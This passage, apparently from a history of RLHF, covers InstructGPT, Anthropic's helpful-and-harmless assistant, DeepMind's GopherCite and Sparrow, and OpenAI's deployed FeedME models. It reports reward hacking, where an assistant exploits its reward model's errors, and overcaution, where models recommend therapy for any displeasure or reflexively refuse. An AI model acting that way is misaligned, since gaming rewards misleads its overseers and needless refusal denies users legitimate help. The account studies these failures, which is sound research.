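The compute figures are more persuasive alongside the result on model size. To get responses that labelers preferred to GPT-3's, a company could train a much larger model or use less than 2% more compute on the model it had. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the second was the better investment, at least for their customers' tasks. The result was even more encouraging for teams without a giant model, because labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, and other models of that size were free to download.

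### A recipe without the ingredients

OpenAI released neither the training data nor the model weights, so a reader could copy the procedure but had to collect new prompts, demonstrations and rankings, and could not check the resulting reward model against OpenAI's. The 2020 project had released its comparisons and its smaller trained models. The public files for InstructGPT are mainly a description of the model, samples of its output on academic tests and a link to the labeling instructions. In the checklist attached to the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues say that they gave all the training details but did not supply the code and data needed to reproduce the main results.

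A capable lab that had read the earlier papers could have done without the InstructGPT paper's new algorithm. It would have worked out most of the engineering details itself, after some months and some failed runs. The paper's evidence was much harder to replace, because it drew on requests from thousands of users, which few other organizations had. That evidence showed that one reward model could serve a wide mix of requests, and how much the training damaged other abilities.

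Without the InstructGPT paper, the wait for that evidence would have depended on who else was collecting it. The paper's conference version lists two Anthropic papers as concurrent work. The second, from April 2022, describes an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

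## Anthropic's assistant, December 2021 to April 2022

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), an interview with the company's president and its chief executive. Anthropic's first paper on the assistant came out in December 2021, before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, and described the aim and some of the tools. The second, in April 2022, described the finished training method.

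### A long prompt and a chat window

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details, and might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant should be right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and it shouldn't pretend to have abilities it lacks. A harmless assistant isn't offensive and politely refuses to help build a bomb. The three aims can conflict, and Askell and colleagues held whoever deploys an assistant responsible for how they define the aims.

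People typed any request they liked into a chat window, saw two responses from the assistant, and picked the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic used this setup both to compare its models and to collect human feedback.

The assistant was a pretrained model with a long prompt. Two researchers had written 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A model given this text before a new request tends to respond in the same way. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior.

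A prompt of that length takes up space and computing every time someone uses the model, so Anthropic trained its effect into the model, a method it called *context distillation*. The program puts the prompt in front of many other texts and records which next tokens the pretrained model then expects. It trains a model that doesn't receive the prompt to make the same predictions, by minimizing

loss(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

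- C is the prompt and X is the text that follows it.
- p₀(X|C) is the probability that the original model gives to X after reading the prompt.
- p_θ(X) is the probability that the model in training, whose parameters are θ, gives to X without the prompt.
- KL is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two models' predictions match.

Distillation is meant to make a model behave as if it had just read the prompt, which differs from fine-tuning it on the prompt itself. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes the model assign more probability to such lists, but it doesn't make the model predict 64 at the start of a new text. Distillation lost a little quality, since people preferred the model with the actual prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

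Anthropic thus had a usable assistant without paying anyone for demonstrations.

### Ranking beats imitation, on some tasks

Askell and colleagues also tested whether models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters learn better from comparisons or from good examples alone. They trained one model to imitate the better text in each pair and another, a reward model, to score the better text higher. They then measured how often each model identified the better text in new pairs. They treated the text to which the imitation model assigned a higher probability as its choice.

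The reward model did much better than the imitating model on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, one of which used OpenAI's published comparisons of summaries. The two models did about equally well on six tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. One explanation is that an imitating model has to learn from either the few best examples or a larger number of mediocre ones, while a model trained on comparisons can also learn from bad text.

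The quality of most writing people ask an assistant for is a matter of degree, so the result favored collecting comparisons. But it applied only to how well models recognize good text, not how well they write it.

The same paper introduced a way to train a reward model with fewer human comparisons. Anthropic first trained the model on millions of pairs from public websites, such as popular and unpopular answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and then on the human comparisons. For models with more than about a billion parameters, the first stage clearly improved accuracy when only 500 comparisons were available for the final task.

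In December 2021, Askell and colleagues wrote that reward-model scores could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, and that they expected this to outperform imitation on some problems. They had collected about 6,000 comparisons to rank their own assistants, but the paper reports no reinforcement learning and no reward model trained on people's conversations with the assistant. It therefore made public that a second company intended to train a general assistant on human comparisons, but not whether this would work.

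### Asking for help and asking for trouble

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that it did. Crowdworkers used much the same chat window, but Anthropic now collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, people asked for help with any text-based task and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something offensive or helping with a crime, a practice called red teaming, and chose the *worse* response.

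Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, with a better assistant in each:

| Stage | Assistant that people talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Model with the distilled prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The same model, usually showing the best of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

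The people who judged the responses had also written the requests, so unlike most of OpenAI's labelers, they knew what the user wanted. But about 30 regular workers did much of the chatting and made up their requests, which are therefore weaker evidence of what the public wants from an assistant.

Anthropic supervised its workers much less closely than OpenAI. It chose them mainly for how well they wrote, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. The training still worked, which suggests that OpenAI's screening tests and detailed instructions were useful but not essential.

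### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Anthropic skipped InstructGPT's first step and started reinforcement learning from the model with the distilled prompt. Bai and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty, following OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries. They set the penalty's weight to 0.001, so a KL divergence of 100 would lower the reward by only 0.1, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

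Anthropic needed many requests to train its assistant on but had no customers to supply them. It took 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations and generated another 369,000 by showing a language model about ten good human requests at a time and having it write more like them. The assistant learned about equally well from either kind. A company without users could therefore still run this step, although the requests its model wrote would resemble those of the people it had hired.

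Bai and colleagues tested when the assistant starts to exploit its reward model. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained assistants to score highly on one reward model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's mistakes. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

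One remedy is to keep collecting feedback on the newest assistant, which Anthropic did for about five weeks. It put its latest models in the chat window, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and roughly once a week trained a new reward model and a new assistant, each from its original starting point. The reward model then had more good responses to tell apart, which is a harder task. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time on the base data and 67% on the online data.

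Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained this way, but those assistants had also learned from more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore tested two assistants trained with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using base data alone and the other an equal mix of all three stages. People preferred the second. Some of its advantage may have come from the crowdworkers, who probably got better at the job during the project.

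The 2017 work and OpenAI's book project had already used fresh feedback. Anthropic showed how much it helps a general assistant, which the InstructGPT paper had not measured.

### An assistant that recommends therapy

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to any slightly sensitive message. If a user expressed any displeasure, the model recommended therapy or other professional help.

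The cause was a conflict between the helpfulness data and the harmlessness data. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at identifying the better response when tested on the other. A model can also score well on harmlessness just by learning to say "I can't answer that", which is far easier than learning to be useful.

The red-teaming instructions made this worse. Because people always continued with the more harmful response, the data contained few examples of how to respond well once a conversation had turned dangerous. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain what is wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, a role they compared to a hostage negotiator's, but from this data it learned mostly what to avoid. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have people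 choose the best response instead of the most harmful one.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest.

This was something other developers could not have learned from InstructGPT, whose labelers had put helpfulness first in the training data.

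### Gains for large models, losses for small ones

Training on human feedback made Anthropic's small models considerably worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the prompt contained no worked examples, its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except a trivia quiz. When the prompt contained examples, they did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues note that nearly all their comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage.

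OpenAI had found losses even at 175 billion parameters, and had mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning to reduce them. The choice of tests explains some of the difference from Anthropic's results, since OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and reading comprehension, which Anthropic didn't test. But both companies used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's PPO model trained without pretraining text lost 3.8 points. OpenAI's supervised model had already lost 2.8 of those points before any reinforcement learning. The demonstrations used to train it, which Anthropic didn't use, may therefore have caused most of the loss on this test, though neither company ran the experiment that would settle this.

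Bai and colleagues also compared their assistant with professional writers, whom they hired to write example conversations. The assistant answered the same requests, and crowdworkers chose which response they preferred. They chose the assistant's response about 57% of the time (the paper also gives the figure as 56%). When the assistant had been trained only to be helpful, they chose its response 51% of the time.

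This is weak evidence that the assistant wrote as well as a professional. Bai and colleagues call many of the requests "softball questions", and the judges came from the same pool of people whose preferences had trained the assistant. When a researcher asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. The researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, and the assistant's muddled reply ended by calling five the smaller number.

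### What each system had that the others lacked

Bai and colleagues compare their work with InstructGPT and Google's chatbot LaMDA. The table is based on their comparison, with some details added from the other two papers.

| | InstructGPT | LaMDA | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 175 billion parameters | 137 billion | 52 billion |
| Human judgments | Rankings | Ratings of single responses | Choices between two responses |
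| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervised training stage | Yes | Yes | No, only the distilled prompt |
| Separate training for safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search for outside facts | No | Yes | No |
| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | Same model that writes the responses | 52 billion |
| Weekly retraining on new feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Measured losses on other tasks | Yes | No | Yes |

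Anthropic concluded that the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. Its assistant shows that a team can do without demonstrations if it starts from a well-prompted model. But Anthropic didn't train an assistant on demonstrations for comparison, so its results don't show whether they are worth paying for.

InstructGPT added that missing comparison, though imperfectly. OpenAI had tested its final model against a supervised one, while Anthropic mainly compared its model with one that had only learned a prompt. OpenAI also had requests from thousands of customers. A reader of Anthropic's paper alone would have known that reinforcement learning can produce a good general assistant, but not how it compares with paying people to write good examples, or whether paying users would notice the difference.

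Anthropic tested best-of-n sampling on general requests, which the InstructGPT paper had not. Its final assistants were as good as picking the best of 64 responses from the prompted model, or better, but this comparison is very rough because the best-of-n test came from an earlier stage of the project with different data. The result was more favorable to reinforcement learning than OpenAI's result with WebGPT.

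Anthropic also released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper. The dataset's page lists all three stages of these comparisons, along with the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had promised in the paper to release later. Each entry is a pair of texts, one chosen and one rejected, so an outside team could train a reward model for a general assistant without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues regretted that such releases were not standard practice. They noted that companies that build such datasets from users' data may cite privacy as a reason not to share them, which they called a challenging issue. They proposed that companies keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They named no company, but OpenAI had just built InstructGPT on customers' requests and kept the data private.

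### How much was under way before InstructGPT

Neither of Anthropic's papers gives dates for its data collection, but several details narrow them down.

Askell and colleagues mention that they wrote their prompt before the TruthfulQA test, which came out in September 2021. By December, the chat window was in use and the distilled model existed. People talked to this kind of model in the first stage of data collection, so that stage could have begun in 2021.

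Anthropic had almost certainly collected a large set of comparisons and used them to train an assistant with reinforcement learning before the InstructGPT preprint appeared on 4 March 2022. It needed both to begin the online stage described in the April paper. That stage took about five weeks, and the paper came out on 12 April, 39 days after the preprint. Even if the online stage had lasted until the day of publication, it would have begun around 8 March. It must have ended earlier, because Anthropic still had to train the final models, test them on people and finish the paper.

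The project probably began before OpenAI's announcement of 27 January, though this is less certain. In the online stage, Anthropic gathered about 4,400 comparisons a week. At that rate, the 96,000 earlier helpfulness comparisons would have taken 22 weeks, which would put the start in early October 2021. At three times that rate, they would have taken about seven weeks, which would put it in mid-January 2022. Anthropic could have worked faster still, so these estimates don't prove that the project began before the announcement.

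The Future of Life Institute interview supports an early start. It was published on 4 March but apparently recorded before mid-February, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refers to a paper that Anthropic published then as forthcoming. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, describes research that uses human feedback to improve the models' responses, and recalls that crowdworkers had asked how to poison a neighbor's dog. If Anthropic had started this project in response to OpenAI's announcement, it would have been only a couple of weeks old at the time of the interview.

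However, the interview doesn't show that reinforcement learning had begun. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the best-of-n and reinforcement learning models relied on data from earlier attacks on the prompted model. The crowdworkers' questions about the dog could date from that earlier stage.

Anthropic's choices differ from OpenAI's on most of the points where InstructGPT departed from earlier work. Anthropic used a large reward model rather than a small one, compared responses in pairs rather than in long rankings, and used no pretraining text in reinforcement learning. This is what one would expect if Anthropic had worked independently, building on the 2020 paper rather than copying InstructGPT.

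But the two companies had personal ties. Dario Amodei, who led the work on Anthropic's reinforcement learning infrastructure, had co-written the original 2017 paper. Both of Anthropic's papers thank InstructGPT authors Jan Leike and Jeff Wu for comments on drafts, and both also thank Paul Christiano, another InstructGPT author. These acknowledgements show that people at OpenAI read Anthropic's work before publication. They don't show what Anthropic learned about InstructGPT in return, when Anthropic first ran reinforcement learning, or whether OpenAI's announcement led it to publish sooner.

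Anthropic would probably have published its work even without InstructGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish research meant to make models more capable, but it counts human feedback as safety research, which it does publish. It was more cautious about products. By its own account, it trained the first version of its assistant Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. Without InstructGPT, outsiders could still have read in April 2022 about a general assistant trained on human feedback, but they could not have tried Anthropic's.

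In the interview, Dario Amodei also said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, were working on human feedback. He saw no need to tell the field to go in that direction.

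## DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, March to September 2022

DeepMind announced GopherCite on 16 March 2022, twelve days after the InstructGPT preprint. GopherCite answers questions and supports each answer with a passage quoted from a web page, much as OpenAI's WebGPT cites its sources. On 22 September, DeepMind announced Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web and has to follow a list of rules. DeepMind trained both systems using human preferences and reinforcement learning.

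### An answer with a quotation attached

GopherCite is built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, which sometimes invented facts. In an example from the announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), Gopher said Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in 1932, 1936 and 1980. The town did not host them in 1936, but a reader could catch the error only by looking it up. GopherCite answered that the town had hosted the Games twice and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the dates.

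The paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), describes the training as a loop:

1. The team showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Raters marked whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning that the quote alone was enough to show it was true.
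2. Supervised fine-tuning taught Gopher to imitate about 5,000 answers that passed both tests.
3. Raters chose between pairs of answers, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from 33,242 pairs. The team had built 5,817 of these automatically from a fact-checking dataset.
4. Reinforcement learning raised the model's reward score, with a KL penalty.

Menick and colleagues ran this loop four times with short-answer questions and twice with questions that need an explanation. They used no human-written demonstrations, which they call a standard but expensive way to start.

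When someone asks a question, GopherCite sends it to Google Search, drafts up to 64 answers from the pages it finds, and shows the one with the highest reward score. The team tested it on 115 questions that people had typed into Google and 121 from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported, with a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points.

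| Source of the answer | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Google) or 16 (Reddit) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model gave only one answer, but best-of-n sampling added more than twice as much. Combining the two helped on the Reddit questions and seemed to hurt slightly on the Google ones. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers more alike, which left less to choose from. The reinforcement learning training had also used four Reddit questions for every Google question. GopherCite was the second project, after WebGPT, in which simply choosing among many drafts produced much of the improvement.

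The human-written answers in the Google dataset, shown with their supporting paragraphs, scored 83.5%. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to these human-written ones about half the time. They preferred GopherCite's answers to highly voted Reddit answers with links 42.9% of the time.

GopherCite can also output "I don't know" when the best answer's reward score falls below a threshold. When the team set the threshold so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Google questions and more than 80% of its answers to Reddit questions were plausible and supported. The result on Google questions is above the human score, but the people had to answer every question. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the language model's probability for its own answer.

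A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% both true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. If no one has written a web page denying that the drink gives people wings, the model has nothing to quote in support of the right answer.

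### Sparrow's rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, with a made-up conversation. In it, an assistant answers questions politely, refers a medical question to a doctor and explains that it is a computer program. They started training from this prompted model and also used it as their main baseline.

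DeepMind then wrote 23 rules for Sparrow. Some prohibit harmful statements, such as threats and insults. Others bar the model from claiming to have a body, offering financial advice, or repeating itself. DeepMind consulted research on harmful language and an in-house lawyer, but didn't intend the list to be complete.

In the first of their two jobs, raters read part of a conversation and chose the best continuation, usually from four. Typically, two of the four came with evidence from a web search, so raters' choices also showed when evidence was useful. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and added 23,412 from GopherCite.

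In the second job, *adversarial probing*, a rater received a single rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 such conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, had worked without specific rules.

Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules help. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53) than when they judged whether the same conversations were harmful in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters with a specific rule were also better at finding violations they might not otherwise have thought of, such as financial advice. The general instruction was still useful because at least 19 of 566 conversations collected with it contained harms that no specific rule covered.

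### Separate scores for preference and rules

Sparrow's preference reward model is trained on comparisons, using the same kind of formula as OpenAI's. The *rule reward model* receives a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all the rules. Developers can also change how much each rule counts without collecting new ratings.

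This design needs less data than a single safety score. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, a rule model trained on a few hundred conversations ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that had learned only whether any rule was broken. With half the data, the figures fell to 81% and 69%.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is its preference score plus its average score for following the rules, with the two rescaled to similar ranges. DeepMind subtracts a small penalty for each token and a large one for bad formatting. Sparrow also generates the user's turns, so it can continue its own conversations. DeepMind prompted Chinchilla to write some of the opening questions, aiming for ones likely to elicit bad responses.

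Sparrow's reinforcement learning algorithm was advantage actor-critic (A2C), which GopherCite had also used. A2C works much like PPO but has no built-in limit on the size of each update, though DeepMind still used a KL penalty. Glaese and colleagues also tried a more complicated algorithm, but it needed more computing and didn't improve performance significantly.

To answer a user, Sparrow drafts eight responses. It writes four directly and bases the other four on short passages from Google results. The system shows the response with the highest combined score:

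score = σ(p − m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

- p is the response's preference score, and m is the average preference score on a set of test data.
- σ is the logistic function, as in the reward-model formula.
- qᵢ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule i.
- n is the number of rules.

Suppose one draft has an average preference score and is certain to follow all 23 rules. Its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A second draft has a preference score one point above average, so its first factor is 0.73. It has only a 1% chance of following one of the rules but is certain to follow the other 22, so its second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. Its overall score is about 0.60, higher than the first draft's, even though it almost certainly breaks a rule. Under this formula, a higher preference score can outweigh a likely rule violation.

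### How well Sparrow did

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Training on preferences alone made people like the responses more but led to more rule violations, a conflict much like the one Anthropic had found between helpfulness and harmlessness.

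When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. The prompted model scored 61% when it had to search every time and 70% when it chose whether to search. The supervised model with best-of-8 sampling reached 76%, so reinforcement learning contributed little to this improvement.

The 78% also leaves out cases in which Sparrow gave no evidence. Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it was needed, so about 66% of those turns had a well-supported answer, compared with about 69% for the supervised model by the same calculation. The stronger argument for reinforcement learning is that, combined with best-of-8 sampling, it gave the best results on preference and rule-following together.

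Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, subtle prejudice, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because web searches often returned convincing support for bad answers, because they had protected raters by collecting less data on these rules, and because many of the people who chose the best responses had never worked with the rules.

Some biases became worse. On questions where the right answer was "I don't know", the bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means balanced answers and 1 means always following the stereotype. A rule against prejudiced statements can't easily prevent a bias that shows only across many answers. The raters were also a narrow group, all native English speakers living in the UK with university degrees.

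### Comparison with InstructGPT

| | InstructGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mixed requests from customers | Factual questions | Conversations, mainly factual |
| Largest language model | 175 billion parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Examples for supervised training | Written by labelers | Model answers that raters approved | Model responses that raters preferred or found acceptable |
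| Human judgments | Rankings of four to nine responses | Choices between two answers, plus ratings of each | Choices among two to five responses, plus ratings on rules |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | One, with 7 billion | Separate ones for preference and rules, with 70 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | A2C | A2C |
| Response shown | First one | Best of up to 64 | Best of 8 |

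GopherCite's reward model was 40 times smaller than its language model, an even larger gap than InstructGPT's. DeepMind trained several generations of reward models during the project, so it had probably settled on small ones before it could read the InstructGPT preprint. One of that paper's most useful engineering findings, that a small reward model can train a much larger language model, would therefore have become public within weeks anyway, though GopherCite showed it only for answers with quotations. For Sparrow, DeepMind instead used full-size reward models and saved memory by having them share most of their layers with the language model.

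### What could have come from InstructGPT

DeepMind began work on GopherCite before OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. Menick and colleagues write that WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, came out while they were developing their own system. Six rounds of ratings and training would also have been hard to fit into the seven weeks between the InstructGPT and GopherCite announcements.

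More evidence comes from a DeepMind paper of early February 2022, in which Ethan Perez and colleagues trained one language model to provoke bad responses from another. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, said in an interview that the project used reinforcement learning code the team had built for other papers, such as GopherCite, and that the code needed almost no changes because only the source of the reward was different (Filan 2022, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*). DeepMind therefore had working code for training language models on human preferences by early February at the latest. It almost certainly wrote that code before the January announcement, because the announcement had come only days earlier and gave little technical detail.

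The citations also suggest that the similarities between GopherCite and InstructGPT are better explained by shared earlier work than by direct influence. Menick and colleagues credit the 2017 paper on robots and games and OpenAI's two papers on training language models from 2019 and 2020, but they don't cite InstructGPT. They could have added it, because they were still checking some of their web references on 19 February, after the announcement. Irving, who had co-written the 2019 paper before moving to DeepMind, helped supervise both GopherCite and Sparrow.

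It is harder to tell whether Sparrow was developed independently of InstructGPT, because it came out more than six months after the InstructGPT paper. But GopherCite already had the main features that Sparrow shares with InstructGPT, including supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on comparisons, and the KL penalty. Sparrow mainly added rules, a separate rule model, and practice conversations with itself, none of which InstructGPT had.

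Glaese and colleagues cite both InstructGPT and the 2020 summarization paper for the repeated cycle of collecting data and training, and for the observation that feedback can be useful even when raters often disagree. They drew more on Anthropic's work. They adapted its aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, and they describe their reinforcement learning as similar to that in Anthropic's April paper. Deep Ganguli, a co-author of that paper, commented on their draft. Neither DeepMind paper thanks any of InstructGPT's authors.

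InstructGPT could still have influenced Sparrow in ways that citations don't show, for example by making DeepMind more willing to fund a large project. Glaese and colleagues, however, say they worked on conversation because they hoped that people and models could eventually discuss difficult cases together, which would help people judge AI behavior they couldn't assess alone.

### What DeepMind published and kept back

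DeepMind published enough detail for a well-funded lab to copy most of the procedure. The papers give many of the training settings, the prompts, GopherCite's full instructions to raters, and Sparrow's complete list of rules with the research behind them. DeepMind also released GopherCite's test answers with their ratings and the 200 conversations it used to check how often Sparrow and the prompted model were correct.

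DeepMind did not release the models, the training code or the comparisons. An outside team could read how the reward models worked but would have had to collect its own ratings to build one. Anthropic's public comparisons were more useful for that purpose.

DeepMind also kept Sparrow out of public use. Irving called it a proof of concept that was not ready to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. By September 2022, DeepMind had shown that it could use human preferences to train a chatbot to answer factual questions and follow rules, but it had not tested the method on the stories, rewrites and brainstorming that made up much of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

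## What OpenAI deployed and what others rebuilt, 2022–2026

While DeepMind kept Sparrow private, OpenAI sold models under the name InstructGPT to anyone with an API account. For most of 2022, these were different models from the ones in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had trained them without reinforcement learning, which many outsiders learned only in November.

### What customers received

OpenAI eventually explained which model was which in a "model index for researchers" on its website. It later removed the page, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for two of the models, and *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, a post on the Chinese developer site CSDN, reproduces much of the rest.

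| Model on the API | Available | Pretrained model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |

*FeedME* is short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI's existing models write responses, and labelers rate the overall quality of each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI keeps only the responses that scored 7, adds demonstrations written by people, and fine-tunes a model to imitate them all. Because it discards every lower-rated response, the model learns nothing from the difference between a 6 and a 2.

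FeedME uses human judgement to choose training examples, whereas PPO uses it to score whatever the model writes during training. If labelers give a 7 to every story that is good enough, FeedME trains the model to write a typical 7 and does not push it to do better. PPO has no such cutoff, because it rewards even a slightly higher score.

The idea behind FeedME was not secret, since Google had trained LaMDA, and DeepMind GopherCite, in similar ways.

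The index also listed the closest API matches for the models in OpenAI's papers. It matched the InstructGPT paper's supervised model with 175 billion parameters to davinci-instruct-beta. It listed "No close matching model on API" for the three InstructGPT models trained with reinforcement learning. Customers never received the models that labelers had preferred to GPT-3 in the paper's main tests.

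This changes how to read some outside research from 2022. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, reported better results than InstructGPT. Outside researchers could reach InstructGPT only through the API, which didn't offer the PPO model from the InstructGPT paper, so the result isn't evidence against that model.

### How readers mistook one model for another

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the models in its paper and the models it deployed. Ouyang and colleagues described the three steps and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In the January announcement, OpenAI also described reinforcement learning, reported how well "the resulting InstructGPT models" had done, and told customers that InstructGPT was now the default. It disclosed only in a footnote that the deployed models were trained on the same human feedback data by a slightly different method, which it promised to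 describe later.

The paper that followed in March didn't describe FeedME. It gave a complete account of PPO, so readers who expected it to explain the models they were using reasonably assumed those models had been trained with PPO.

For months, even people who studied these models closely mistakenly believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A writer known as Janus had published a long post on the forum LessWrong about the model's "mode collapse", a tendency to give nearly the same response every time when many would do. In the original title, Janus attributed this to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted in November 2022, Janus reported hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. Janus had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the mistake.

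At that point, the January footnote was the only statement from OpenAI about the difference that Janus knew of. A commenter then pointed to the newly published index. Another commenter reported asking OpenAI's Jan Leike which models had written the responses that labelers rated 7. Leike answered that they came from a "mix of previously trained models", and that very few, if any, came from models that had only been pretrained.

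OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether any of the earlier models had been trained with PPO. If some had, text-davinci-002 was trained partly to imitate the outputs of reinforcement learning, and could have picked up the mode collapse from them. Otherwise, supervised fine-tuning alone produced it.

People also disagreed about what RLHF means. Some count FeedME as reinforcement learning, since the next model is trained on the model's own highest-rated responses. Others reserve the term for methods like PPO. Text-davinci-002 was arguably "trained with RLHF" under the looser definition, but not under the one in OpenAI's announcement, which had defined RLHF as training a reward model and then using PPO.

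### Did OpenAI mislead people?

In February 2025 a LessWrong user accused OpenAI of lying about its research, citing this episode. Another user replied that OpenAI had not explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. This user thought the documentation made the mistake easy for anyone who wasn't reading very carefully, and that OpenAI as an organization did little to clear it up, although individual researchers did.

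The accuser responded with a challenge to name one person who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the publication of the index, which the accuser dated to October 2022. The accuser was less certain about the period after that. At least part of the version people quote must be later than October, because it lists text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November.

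The case that OpenAI misled its readers is strong. It announced one set of models with test results from another, used the same name for both, and took about ten months to publish the explanation it had promised. The claim that OpenAI lied is harder to support, because no public evidence shows that anyone there intended the confusion. The footnote was in the announcement from the first day, and a company trying to deceive people about its training method would have had little reason to write it.

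Webson and Pavlick avoided the Instruct models in 2021 as "inappropriate for reproducible research". Their decision looks prudent in hindsight, because even after the InstructGPT paper came out, researchers who used the API didn't know how OpenAI had trained the models.

### What comparing 002 with 003 can show

Since text-davinci-002 used supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 used PPO, the difference between them seems to show how much reinforcement learning adds. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared them soon after text-davinci-003 came out. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result.

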